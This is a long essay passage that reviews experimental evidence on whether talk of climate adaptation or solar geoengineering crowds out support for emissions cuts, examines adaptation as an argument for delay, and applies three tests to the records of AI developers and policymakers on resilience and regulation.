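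The textbook case of risk compensation is a driver who puts on a seat belt and then drives less carefully. *Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings on attitudes towards climate change mitigation* (Howell et al., 2016) notes that researchers have observed such behaviour in several settings, but that the evidence overall is mixed. The comparison with climate is also imperfect, because the driver takes on the extra risk himself and arrives sooner, while one citizen's emissions make almost no difference to her own climate. Any crowding out of mitigation therefore has to work mainly through politics, for example if she stops caring whether a carbon tax passes.

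Many writers call this worry "moral hazard", a term from insurance. An owner whose house is insured against fire has less reason to pay for precautions, because the insurer will bear most of the loss. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes how the legal scholar Albert Lin applied the idea to geoengineering research, with the government as the insurer and the public as the insured. The idea fits adaptation less well, because a town that builds a sea wall hasn't passed its losses to anyone. It pays for the wall and still bears any damage the wall doesn't prevent. Other countries and later generations do bear much of the harm from the town's emissions, but they would bear it without the wall too.

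Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, call "moral hazard" a misnomer and suggest "risk compensation" or "lack of self-control". Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, list "mitigation deterrence" and "crowding out" among the alternatives. "Crowding out" is the most useful of these because it names the result, a loss of support or money for prevention, without assuming a cause.

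### Experiments in which support rose

Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, asked one group to consider how their area could adapt to sea-level rise, and did not ask a second group. The first group was more willing to reduce its own emissions, whether or not its members believed climate change was real. The gain in general support for mitigation was less certain. The question also reminded only the first group that the sea is rising, so it is impossible to tell whether thinking about adaptation or thinking about the danger made the difference.

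In *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018) showed 2,000 Americans different versions of a short news article about a higher gasoline tax. According to the researchers' account in The Conversation, the comparison group's version warned of an "environmental catastrophe" if the country did too little about warming. The other versions said warming would make households pay more for electricity, $500 a year more for electricity, or more for both electricity and food. Readers of these versions supported the tax slightly more than the comparison group did, and the increase was larger when the article gave a specific figure.

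Greenhill and his colleagues concluded that campaigners need not avoid discussing adaptation. However, the original fear was that adaptation would sound like a manageable alternative to cutting emissions, and an article about how expensive adaptation is counters that impression. The experiment mostly shows that describing a concrete cost persuades people slightly more than describing a vague catastrophe.

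Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, tested a more encouraging message. They recruited 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers, of whom 369 answered the main question. One group watched a 90-second video about how cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop, can make a farm more resilient to climate change. Another watched a video about how the same crops help with mitigation, and a control group watched no video. In the adaptation group, 75 percent supported Norway's agreement to reduce farm emissions, compared with 66 percent of the mitigation group and 54 percent of the control group.

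The adaptation and mitigation groups did not differ significantly, so perhaps any video about farming and climate would have helped. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because the adaptation group already scored higher than the control group before the video. On a seven-point scale, the adaptation group averaged 4.92 after the video and the control group 4.47. On a similar question beforehand, the averages were 4.8 and 4.5. That earlier gap could easily have arisen by chance, but it is more than half the size of the final one.

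The videos had no visible effect on what the farmers did. Between 15 and 17 percent of each group applied for that year's cover-crop subsidy, although about half of all the farmers had said they intended to. Byfuglien and colleagues also summarise a 2021 set of five experiments by Urban and others in four countries. In two of them, people who focused on adaptation first viewed mitigation more favourably.

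None of these studies found the drop in support for prevention that people who argue against discussing adaptation expect. That finding is better established than the increases in support the studies report, which could come from reminding people of the danger or, among the farmers, partly from chance.

### Who responds

In their first experiment, Carrico and colleagues had participants read one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology. The versions said that it improved efficiency, that it reduced emissions, or that it made farms less vulnerable to drought, which was the adaptation message. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more supportive of a subsidy for the technology than moderates who read either of the other versions. A second experiment did not replicate this result. The researchers found no evidence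 in either experiment that discussing adaptation reduced support for mitigation.

Later summaries of this work are less careful and disagree with each other. Byfuglien and colleagues write that the adaptation articles increased the public's support for agricultural mitigation and adaptation policies, but they don't mention that the effect was confined to moderates or that it failed to replicate. Howell and colleagues take the results to suggest that information about mitigation, and not about adaptation, increases support for mitigation. Moreover, a subsidy for a technology that saves water in a drought and also cuts emissions is both adaptation and mitigation, so support for it is weak evidence of whether the moderates wanted more prevention.

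Howell and colleagues tested whether people's reactions to texts about climate change depended on how concerned they were about it. In 2014 they gave each of 800 British adults one of four texts, which presented either adaptation or mitigation as the response and either individuals or the government as responsible for it. Neither the type of response nor who was responsible had an overall effect on any of six measures, including a set of questions on whether people would be less concerned about mitigation if the government took adaptation measures.

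Among participants who were less concerned about the climate beforehand, those who read the adaptation text believed more strongly that climate change was real, were more willing to act and were more supportive of emissions policy than those who read about mitigation. Participants who were already concerned tended to respond more strongly to the mitigation text. The researchers think motivated reasoning is a likely explanation. Someone who dislikes new taxes and rules may start to doubt the problem when a text offers them as the solution, whereas flood defences are less threatening. These effects were weak compared with the effect of prior concern. Every participant read about either adaptation or mitigation, so the study cannot show how people would have responded if they had read about neither.

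American party politics follows a similar pattern. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2026) ran two preregistered experiments in *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation*. Republicans supported adaptation more than mitigation, especially when the questions presented adaptation as a response to extreme weather and didn't mention climate change. Democrats preferred mitigation, and the wording didn't have this effect on them.

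Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) report results for 1,516 Republicans in an earlier working paper on the first experiment, *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*. Leaving out climate change raised support for adaptation policies from 4.23 to 4.59 on a seven-point scale. Support for mitigation policies, measured afterwards, was 4.17 with one wording and 4.18 with the other. So a mayor who talks about storms without mentioning the climate may win some Republicans' support for flood defences without reducing their support for emissions policy, at least immediately afterwards. But everyone answered the adaptation questions first, so the experiment can't show what they would have said about mitigation if nobody had mentioned adaptation.

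### When money for one comes out of the other

It is easy to support both mitigation and adaptation in a survey where neither costs anything. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) asked 2,182 Germans to each divide ten euros between mitigation projects and adaptation projects in Germany. Participants could not keep any of the money, and the researchers paid out a random tenth of the decisions. All participants read about both options. Most also read a text about future heatwaves, floods and droughts, and the predicted severity and location varied between versions.

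| Risk described in the text | Average given to mitigation, in euros out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Slightly worse weather in Germany this decade | 5.77 |
| Drastically worse weather in Germany this decade | 5.33 |
| Slightly worse weather worldwide by 2100 | 5.51 |
| Drastically worse weather worldwide by 2100 | 5.87 |
| No risk text | 5.30 |

A frightening text about Germany shifted about 0.4 euros from mitigation to adaptation, compared with a mild text about Germany. A frightening text about the whole world shifted almost as much in the opposite direction. This is a problem for the risk salience hypothesis, because making a danger feel real may increase demand for protection more than demand for prevention. Heckenhahn and colleagues therefore advise against the common practice of stressing local and immediate damage to build support for emissions cuts.

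The bottom row weakens this advice. People who read no risk text gave 5.30 euros to mitigation, almost exactly what people gave after the frightening text about Germany. This comparison suggests that the frightening text didn't reduce donations to mitigation, and that the unusual result is how much people gave after the mild one. The comparison is rough because the no-text group had only 188 members and differed somewhat from the others in age and gender. The design also forces each euro for adaptation to come out of mitigation, whereas a real government can raise or cut both budgets.

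Surveys that don't force a choice suggest that most people see no conflict between mitigation and adaptation. In two European samples of 616 and 309 people, *Hand in hand* (2015) found that people willing to reduce emissions were usually willing to prepare for climate impacts as well. *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* (Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues, 2026) found support for both kinds of policy among 27,910 respondents in nine countries. This is what one would expect if general concern about the climate drives both attitudes. These results don't rule out a small loss of support for one when the other gets more attention.

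### Solar geoengineering as a harder test

Talk of adaptation may do little to weaken support for emissions cuts, since measures such as sea walls don't stop the warming. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, perhaps quickly and cheaply, so talk of it should be more likely to weaken that support than talk of any other remedy.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran one of the most careful tests, a preregistered experiment with 2,284 Americans in 2022. To disguise its purpose, they had everyone read about abortion and gene editing. One group also read about climate change and solar geoengineering, a second about climate change and ordinary emissions cuts, and a third about racism. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence of their earnings to a climate charity and click on a climate petition. They also answered opinion questions, with a bonus scheme meant to reward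 honest answers.

| Measure | Geoengineering text | Emissions-cuts text | No climate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to reduce own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

People who read about geoengineering did not differ significantly on any measure from people who read nothing about the climate. Because a small study can miss a real effect, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also calculated how large an effect their data could exclude. They could rule out a change of more than 5 percentage points in the share of people who donated and of more than 0.21 points in support for the carbon tax, and they consider anything smaller negligible. That seems fair for the tax, but only about 15 percent of people donated, so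 a fall of 5 points would mean losing a third of the donors.

The largest difference in the table is that people who read about emissions cuts intended to reduce their own emissions more than people who read about geoengineering did. The researchers found this difference statistically significant in an analysis they had not planned. They do not count it as crowding out, because the emissions text seems to have raised intentions and the geoengineering text did not lower them below the third group's.

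They are right if the alternative to a story about geoengineering is no climate story. But a newspaper may have room for only one climate story that day, and a story about a remedy may replace one about emissions. The relevant comparison is then with the emissions text. Prevention could lose support because people heard less about it, even if nobody found the remedy reassuring.

Merk and Wagner found a larger difference of this kind on Facebook, where their advertisements for a big American environmental group reached about 340,000 users. In the first of three experiments, advertisements that presented solar geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy attracted about as many "likes" for the group as advertisements about clean technology. The second experiment asked users interested in the environment to sign up for the group's newsletter. Among liberals, 2.06 percent signed up after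 an advertisement about cutting emissions, but only 0.89 to 1.32 percent did so after advertisements about solar geoengineering or carbon removal. Moderates also signed up less often after the latter advertisements, while the differences among conservatives were not significant. The third experiment repeated these messages but counted likes, and its results were mixed.

Merk and Wagner conclude that there is little to no support for crowding out or its opposite. The newsletter result deserves a bit more weight than that conclusion gives it, because signing up takes more effort than liking a post and the sign-up rate among liberals fell by at least a third. But the advertisements about geoengineering and carbon removal were longer and more complicated. Some also invited users to support work on those technologies instead of emissions cuts, so people who ignored them may have cared about prevention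 as much as ever.

Countries also respond to what other countries do, which a test on individual readers can't capture. Cherry and colleagues had 120 students play a game in groups of three. In each round, a player had 100 units of play money, which counted towards real earnings, and could invest some of it in mitigation to reduce the group's losses. In half of the sessions, from the sixth round on, players could then also choose a level of solar geoengineering at no cost. The highest level anyone chose applied to all three players, and both too much and too little were harmful.

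Players invested an average of 41.0 units in mitigation with the geoengineering option and 32.6 without it. Investment started at about 48 units in both kinds of session and declined in both, as it usually does in such games, so the option slowed the decline. A likely reason is that mitigation reduced the need for geoengineering, which gave players some protection against a partner who wanted a lot of it. They needed that protection because the groups used about 25 percent more geoengineering than was best for them. Most adaptation doesn't threaten neighbours in this way, so this result is probably weak evidence about measures such as sea walls.

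Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo compare five earlier geoengineering studies. One found that reading about solar geoengineering reduced support for mitigation, two found an increase, and two found no effect among ordinary citizens. They point out that the two studies that found no effect had the strongest designs. That is encouraging, though five studies are too few to establish a pattern.

### From citizens to governments

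The experiments weaken the argument for avoiding public discussion of adaptation. They give little reason to expect that explaining flood defences to the public will cause a large drop in support for emissions cuts. But policy can shift without much change in public opinion.

In one of the five studies, a climate disaster game by Andrews, Delton and Kline, some participants played citizens and others played policymakers. The citizens did not do less to prevent disaster when geoengineering became available, but the policymakers somewhat expected them to. A government could therefore weaken its emissions policy because it wrongly believes that voters' support has fallen. Merk and Wagner likewise suspect that crowding out depends more on vested interests and on what policymakers believe about public opinion than on public opinion itself.

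A reader on a geoengineering mailing list made a related objection to the experiment in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, arguing that elites would decide how geoengineering affects emissions policy, with little regard for what the public thinks. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo accept that their results may not hold for decision-makers, but add that decision-makers in many countries have to take some account of the public. Both points seem right, and they imply that experiments on citizens can rule out one cause of crowding out but not others. For example, a finance ministry with a fixed climate budget can move money from railways to sea walls even if adaptation makes nobody feel safer.

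Participants in the experiments also typically read one neutral text once and answered questions straight away, whereas industries with an interest in delay may promote adaptation for years, and not neutrally. Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, argues that public debate already tends to focus on adaptation, carbon removal and reflecting sunlight, and that relying on them deters mitigation. The experiments can't refute this, because they test the effect of hearing about a remedy, not of a government building its plans around one.

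Better evidence would come from following countries or cities to see whether those that adapt more go on to cut emissions less. Studies that test this directly are hard to find, and a simple comparison would be misleading. A rich city with worried voters and a competent planning office will probably do a lot of both, which could hide any crowding out. Where climate policy is unpopular, the comparison could suggest crowding out that isn't happening. Bayes and colleagues note that the governors of Florida and Texas have funded large resilience projects without directly acknowledging a need to address climate change. Those states might well have avoided emissions policy without the projects, so the projects aren't clear evidence that adaptation replaced prevention.

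A convincing study would need some towns to receive adaptation money for reasons unrelated to their politics. A national grant scheme with a cut-off would work, if towns just above the cut-off got flood defences and very similar towns just below it did not. Researchers could then compare the two groups' decisions on transport, buildings and energy over the next ten years.

### The missing experiment for AI

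No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about defences against AI harms changes people's support for regulating AI or pausing its development. The climate results are only weak evidence that it would not cause a large loss of support, because many people have held views on climate change for years, while their views on AI are probably less settled and may be easier to change in either direction.

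Who delivers the message may also matter. In Merk and Wagner's first experiment, the clearest reactions were to an advertisement that called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse". It attracted more conservatives and fewer liberals than a similar attack on the oil industry that didn't mention geoengineering. A leading AI developer's foundation now funds work on resilience, and people may respond differently to the same message about resilience if it comes from a developer rather than a hospital.

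A good experiment would randomly assign people to four groups:

- The first reads nothing about AI.
- The second reads about a danger, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals.
- The third reads the same text plus a description of defences, such as backup systems and early access to new models for security teams.
- The fourth reads about the danger and about restrictions on developers.

Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the remedy from the effect of the danger, which Evans and her co-authors could not do. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much support prevention loses when participants read a story about defences instead of one about restrictions. The outcomes should include support for licensing powerful models and for a pause, as well as something that requires participants to give up money or effort, such as a donation from their earnings. The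 researchers should ask again a month later. They should also repeat the test with a danger that defences might not contain, such as loss of control over an AI system, because a backup generator that reassures people about the first danger may seem absurd to them as a response to the second.

The sample would need roughly 2,100 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall in public support for a restriction from 50 to 45 percent. Most of the climate experiments on adaptation were far smaller.

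This would answer the question for citizens, but lawmakers would need a separate trial. Researchers could offer briefings on AI to the offices of a random selection of the more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some briefings would cover only resilience, some only restrictions, and some both. The researchers would then record which bills the legislators sponsored and how they voted over the following two years. AI companies would be harder to study because researchers can't randomly assign a developer's safety budget.

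## Adaptation as an argument for delay

Oil executives, think tanks and officials who oppose emissions rules also recommend adaptation. They often make a delay argument, which, unlike denial, accepts that a hazard is real but justifies postponing prevention. For example, someone might argue that the planet is warming but people will adjust, so there is no hurry to cut emissions. The first two claims are true, at least for some people and some amount of warming, so the dispute is about whether they justify delaying the cuts.

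### Adaptation in the delay typologies

In *Discourses of climate delay* (2020), Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues drew up a widely used list of arguments for delay. They started with arguments they already knew as researchers, then refined the list using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media coverage from four countries. The final list has twelve arguments in four groups, and the arguments in each group amount to answering no to a different question.

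| Question | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Redirect responsibility | Other countries emit more than we do |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Push non-transformative solutions | Electric planes are coming soon |
| Is cutting emissions desirable, given the costs? | Emphasise the downsides | Dearer energy will hurt the poor |
| Is cutting emissions still possible? | Surrender | Catastrophe is certain, so we can only adapt |

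Adaptation comes up only under surrender, the view that society can't change enough to cut emissions or that it is already too late. But many people who use adaptation to argue for delay are optimists. They say that warming will be manageable and that cutting emissions would make people poorer, an argument that belongs in the third group.

Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that people may use these arguments in good faith, and they don't try to judge motives. They also don't report how often the arguments are used. In *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, Stern (2020) adds that advocates of climate action can cause delay too, for instance by insisting on nothing less than transformational change.

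*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) counts claims in 255,449 documents from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs, covering 1998 to 2020. It uses a classifier trained on paragraphs that volunteers had labelled. Claims that climate policy is harmful made up more than 40 percent of the think tanks' claims in the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives narrowly passed a cap-and-trade bill.

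The paper's list of claims includes "Better to adapt", but only at its most detailed level, which had too few labelled examples to train the classifier, so the paper gives no figure for it. The 40 percent figure is a poor substitute because that category covers complaints about adaptation policy as well as mitigation.

A later study, *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, 2026), examined speeches in the US Congress from 1994 to 2024. Claims that climate solutions raise costs made up about 34 percent of all contrarian claims. Denial persisted as delay arguments multiplied. The researchers also matched each of Lamb's twelve arguments to a claim on their revised list, and none of the matches is about adapting. Neither study measured how common adaptation is as an argument for delay, so people who call it a favourite tactic of the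 fossil fuel industry are relying on examples.

The reasoning itself has had closer study. Flack, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change*, took about 20 paragraphs for each of 46 claims and reconstructed the typical argument. For "better to adapt" it runs roughly as follows:

1. Climate action reduces wealth.
2. Wealth makes people more resilient.
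3. Failing to cut emissions will not reduce wealth or the ability to adapt.
4. It is therefore better to adapt than to cut emissions.

The third premise, which speakers usually leave unstated, is false because floods and heat also destroy wealth. But the argument requires only the weaker claim that unchecked warming would reduce people's wealth less than preventing it would. That may also be false, but finding out requires an economic estimate.

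Flack and colleagues found fallacies in all 46 claims, which is less surprising given how they selected paragraphs. They replaced any paragraph that argued only that something was probable. A careful case for adapting first would argue this way, so they would have excluded it.

### ExxonMobil's version

Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of ExxonMobil and later Donald Trump's first secretary of state, gave the best-known optimistic version of this argument at the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2012. Asked about climate change, he first said that ExxonMobil had long taken part in the IPCC and was "very current on the science", according to the transcript excerpted in Solving for Pattern (2012). He agreed that rising carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet.

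He then said that if changing weather moved the areas where crops grow, "we'll adapt to that", as quoted by the campaign group Oil Change International. E&E News' *For Tillerson, climate change is an 'engineering problem'* reports that he rejected the "fear factor" behind claims that we "just have to stop this". He also thought humanity had more pressing priorities. Smithsonian magazine's *Head of World's Largest Oil Company* (2012) reports him saying that the poorest people had no fossil fuels to burn and that their lives would improve immeasurably if they did.

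None of this is climate denial, and the point about energy poverty is serious. The argument is weakest in its use of "we", because some people are much less able to adapt than others. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rex Tillerson and "We'll Adapt" to Climate Change* suggests that in countries where many people are subsistence farmers, adapting could mean uprooting whole economies and risking famine. If the best land for wheat moves north, a large grain company can buy fields in Canada, but a farmer in Mali can't follow the crop across a border. Tillerson also called the problem an engineering one without offering the specification or budget that engineers work from.

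### The fight over the endangerment finding

Adaptation has also become part of a legal dispute over American climate policy. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" gave the agency a legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. The EPA decided that people's ability to adapt was outside the scope of the finding. It said that considering adaptation would be like considering the availability of asthma medication when deciding whether ordinary air pollution is dangerous.

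*The Endangerment Finding's disqualifying systemic biases, part 2*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this exclusion unreasonable. It compares the exclusion to assessing the health risks of winter without considering warm clothes and heated buildings. Its best evidence is a 2017 EPA analysis that put damage to US coastal property this century at $3.6 trillion under high emissions. Moving to a moderate emissions path would reduce that by only 2.6 percent, while well-planned adaptation would reduce it by about three-quarters.

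CEI is right that an eighty-year forecast of damage should account for what people will do to protect themselves, such as raising sea walls. But the figures don't show that greenhouse gases are harmless, because more than $800 billion of damage remains after adaptation, and the cost of adapting is also a harm.

Coastal property is also an example that favours CEI. Sea level responds slowly to emissions, so a total that runs from now to 2100 includes many decades of damage that no emissions cut could prevent. The US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment, which drew on the same EPA work, also reported results for 2090 alone. In that year, the moderate path avoids 22 percent of the coastal damage, 48 percent of the wages lost to heat, and 58 percent of the cost of deaths from extreme temperatures.

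In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a draft report by its Climate Working Group, five researchers who doubt mainstream conclusions about climate risk. They used adaptation to argue that warming is less dangerous than most assessments suggest. Affordable energy protects people from extreme temperatures, they wrote, for example by letting them run air conditioners, so expensive energy could lead to deaths. They added that American emissions cuts would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate. More than 85 scientists wrote a long rebuttal. In September the US National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health was accurate and that the evidence had since grown stronger.

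The EPA rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026, mainly arguing that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global warming, but also that such regulation would be futile. The states, cities and environmental groups challenging the repeal say the agency changed its evidence for the futility argument. They write in a July motion, quoted in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), that the EPA's proposal had relied on the working group's draft, while the final rule "purported to eschew reliance on that report" and used a new analysis that the public had not seen. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls the complaint trivial.

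The argument that mitigation is futile and the argument for adaptation support each other. If no rule can make a noticeable difference to the climate, adapting is the only thing left to do. Lamb's typology classes this argument as surrender. Almost no single policy can make a noticeable difference alone, because no one country's cars cause most of the warming. Flack and colleagues class the demand that one policy solve the whole problem as an "impossible expectations" fallacy.

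The first opponents sued on 18 February, and a coalition that included Massachusetts and California followed on 19 March. In April the court declined to set dates for the main arguments (Menton 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). The case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*), so the repeal could be overturned.

### The case for growth first

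People can also favor putting adaptation first in good faith, and the best argument for it concerns the world's poorest people. Cutting emissions today will barely change the weather for decades, while a paved road, a clinic or a storm warning can save lives next year and also helps with hazards unrelated to warming. Economic growth will usually do more than an emissions cut to protect a poor family in Bangladesh or Malawi in the near term.

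In a 2005 study, the economist Matthew Kahn found that natural disasters killed fewer people in richer countries, even though those countries did not have fewer disasters. He estimated that a country of 100 million people would lose about 944 people a year to disasters if its income were $2,000 a head, and about 180 if it were $14,000.

The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg makes a similar case about rising seas. According to CEI, he cites a 2014 study estimating that, under high emissions, floods in 2100 could affect up to 4.6 percent of the world's population if countries only maintained their present sea defences. Lomborg calculates that if they kept raising those defences, the number of people flooded each year would fall from 3.4 million in 2000 to 15,000 in 2100.

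Pielke adds a political argument, which he calls the iron law of climate policy. It holds that economic growth takes priority when emissions targets conflict with it. He concludes that governments should make clean energy cheap, because they will never raise the price of dirty energy enough.

Bill Gates brought these ideas to a much larger audience in an October 2025 memo, shortly before the COP30 climate conference in Brazil. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, especially for the poor, but would not end humanity. He wanted leaders to judge their policies by how much they improve lives and to worry less about temperature alone. He cited a finding by the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half when the projections include expected economic growth in poor countries.

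Critics replied quickly. The economist Jeffrey Sachs called the memo "pointless, vague, unhelpful and confusing", and objected that it set poverty reduction against climate action when the world needs both. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer feared that opponents of climate policy would misuse it. Trump soon did, claiming that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong about climate change. Gates had not said this, and he called Trump's reading a gigantic misunderstanding.

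The evidence also has problems. Lomborg's figures assume that countries will pay for higher dikes, including countries that can't afford the ones they need now. CEI cites a fall in annual deaths from extreme weather, from about 485,000 in the 1920s to about 14,000 in the past decade. Deaths have fallen over the long term, but this comparison exaggerates the decline because much of the 1920s figure comes from one drought and famine in China, in which some three million people died during a period of civil war.

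A more basic problem is that people often use growth-first, which is advice about how to help poor countries, to defend the emissions of rich ones. The argument gives Malawi, which emits very little, a good reason to build clinics before cutting emissions from its power stations, but it doesn't justify repealing vehicle standards in the United States unless the money saved goes to Malawi. In 2025 the American government was cutting foreign aid as well as climate rules. Gates criticised the aid cuts, which makes his version of the argument more consistent than that of many people who quoted him.

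### Three tests

The same sentence about adapting can come from someone who wants sea walls and from someone who mainly wants to avoid a carbon tax. Three questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the speaker pay for adaptation, or name somebody who should?
2. Does the speaker name a level of hazard at which adaptation would fail?
3. Does the speaker support any prevention that could actually happen?

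On the second question, someone who has thought seriously about adaptation should have some idea of where it stops working. On the third, a vote, a donation or a position on a particular bill is better evidence than a general statement of support.

ExxonMobil does badly, though not as badly as its critics might expect. It has adapted its own business. In the 1990s Mobil, which later merged with Exxon, and other companies, including an Exxon affiliate, allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise when they designed a gas project off Nova Scotia. In his 2012 remarks, Tillerson offered farmers nothing similar. At his confirmation hearing in January 2017, he told senators that the consequences of climate change "could be serious enough that action should be taken", according to SEJ's *Tillerson Admits Climate Risk, Avoids Exxon's Role In Sowing Doubt*. He thereby conceded that adaptation might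 not be enough, but did not say how serious the consequences would have to be.

ExxonMobil seems to pass the third test, because it has publicly favoured a carbon tax since 2009, but a company that backs a tax only because it expects the tax to fail is not supporting prevention. In 2021 Greenpeace's British investigative unit secretly filmed one of ExxonMobil's lobbyists saying that no such tax would ever pass and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil disowned his remarks. The company had also promised in 2008 to stop funding several groups that denied climate change, but it went on funding some contrarians, according to Skeptical Science.

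Gates passes the first test easily. In November 2025 his foundation committed $1.4 billion over four years to helping small farmers adapt. He also passes the third, because he has invested heavily in companies that develop clean energy, although he had shut down most of his climate policy advocacy earlier that year. He is weakest on the second, because he writes in the memo that people will be able to live and thrive in most places on Earth for the foreseeable future but doesn't say how much warming would change that.

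The tests don't reveal motives. In *Resilience and Adaptation* (Bradley, 2024), Robert Bradley, a free-market energy writer, argues that the "climate dollar" should go to resilience and adaptation rather than mitigation. He fails the third test, but he hides nothing, and there is no reason to doubt that he believes his argument. His failure does show that his case against mitigation depends little on adaptation. He thinks emissions cuts waste money in any case, and would presumably still oppose them if adaptation turned out to be harder than he expects.

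### The tests applied to AI

AI executives make statements much like Tillerson's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "society is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". He expected living through the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". Unlike Tillerson, he added the condition that developers must first solve the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

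Much of the lobbying in 2025 concerned three measures. The first was a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The second was California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The third was New York's similar RAISE Act. Andreessen Horowitz, the third company below, is a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.

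| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI rules | Had asked the White House for federal law to override state rules | Opposed | Supported |
| SB 53 | Asked the governor to treat companies that follow federal or EU arrangements as complying | Endorsed | Warned that many state AI bills could be unconstitutional |
| RAISE Act | Supported the version that became law | Supported the version that became law | Opposed |

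OpenAI passes the first test, since its foundation has committed money to resilience. It does better than Gates on the second because it has named a point at which adaptation is not enough. In a November 2025 statement on AI policy, it called for a resilience effort modelled on the cybersecurity industry and wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them.

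OpenAI's record on the third test is mixed. In 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The November statement says that AI at its present level should face minimal additional regulation. The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature first passed it, prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated the removal of that clause before signing, and the version OpenAI supported mostly requires disclosure. So OpenAI supports prevention in principle for future systems but resists most binding restrictions on current ones. Altman would probably answer that this is the right order because today's systems aren't dangerous enough to justify more. That position is coherent, but it requires him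 to be willing to say when systems have become dangerous enough.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among the main donors to Leading the Future, along with Andreessen Horowitz. The campaign group has more than $100 million and opposes state AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI says the company itself doesn't fund the group.

Andreessen Horowitz argues that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. That would put nearly all regulation on the adaptive side of Bernardi and colleagues' causal chain. The firm reasonably argues that small companies can't afford the compliance staff that large ones can. But it still fails the third test, at least for domestic model developers, and its spending on elections makes that failure matter more. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber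 of Progress, took a similar line when they lobbied against SB 53, even though it restricts no capability.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that has backed both prevention and adaptation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. He suggested taxing AI companies' revenue, including Anthropic's, to help pay for the adjustment. Anthropic also opposed the ban on state rules, supported limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. In April 2026 it combined prevention with adaptation when it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because the model was so good at finding software flaws, and gave selected companies and open-source projects early access so they could repair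 their systems.

Anthropic's record has weak points too. In February 2026 it loosened its earlier promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused it in October 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. A company can be right to support a rule that benefits it, but self-interest is a reason to examine Anthropic's proposals as closely as ExxonMobil's carbon tax proposal.

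The Trump administration's record is harder to classify. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains adaptation measures, including a centre for sharing information about AI security threats and a requirement that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But the federal agency that helps hospitals and power companies defend themselves against hackers lost about a third of its staff that year. The plan also discouraged federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules, and a December executive order set up a task force to sue such states. The administration supported one kind of prevention, export controls on chips, but relaxed them that month by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

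The AI cases also give a reason to ask whether people who recommend adaptation support the disclosure it depends on. A coastal town can measure the sea without an oil company's permission, but a hospital preparing for AI-assisted attacks relies heavily on what developers choose to reveal about their newest models. Incident reports and published test results are therefore useful even to people who want resilience but have no interest in restricting AI. A company or trade group that recommends adaptation but lobbies against mandatory incident reporting makes adaptation harder as well as delaying prevention.

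## How much to spend on prevention and how much on adaptation

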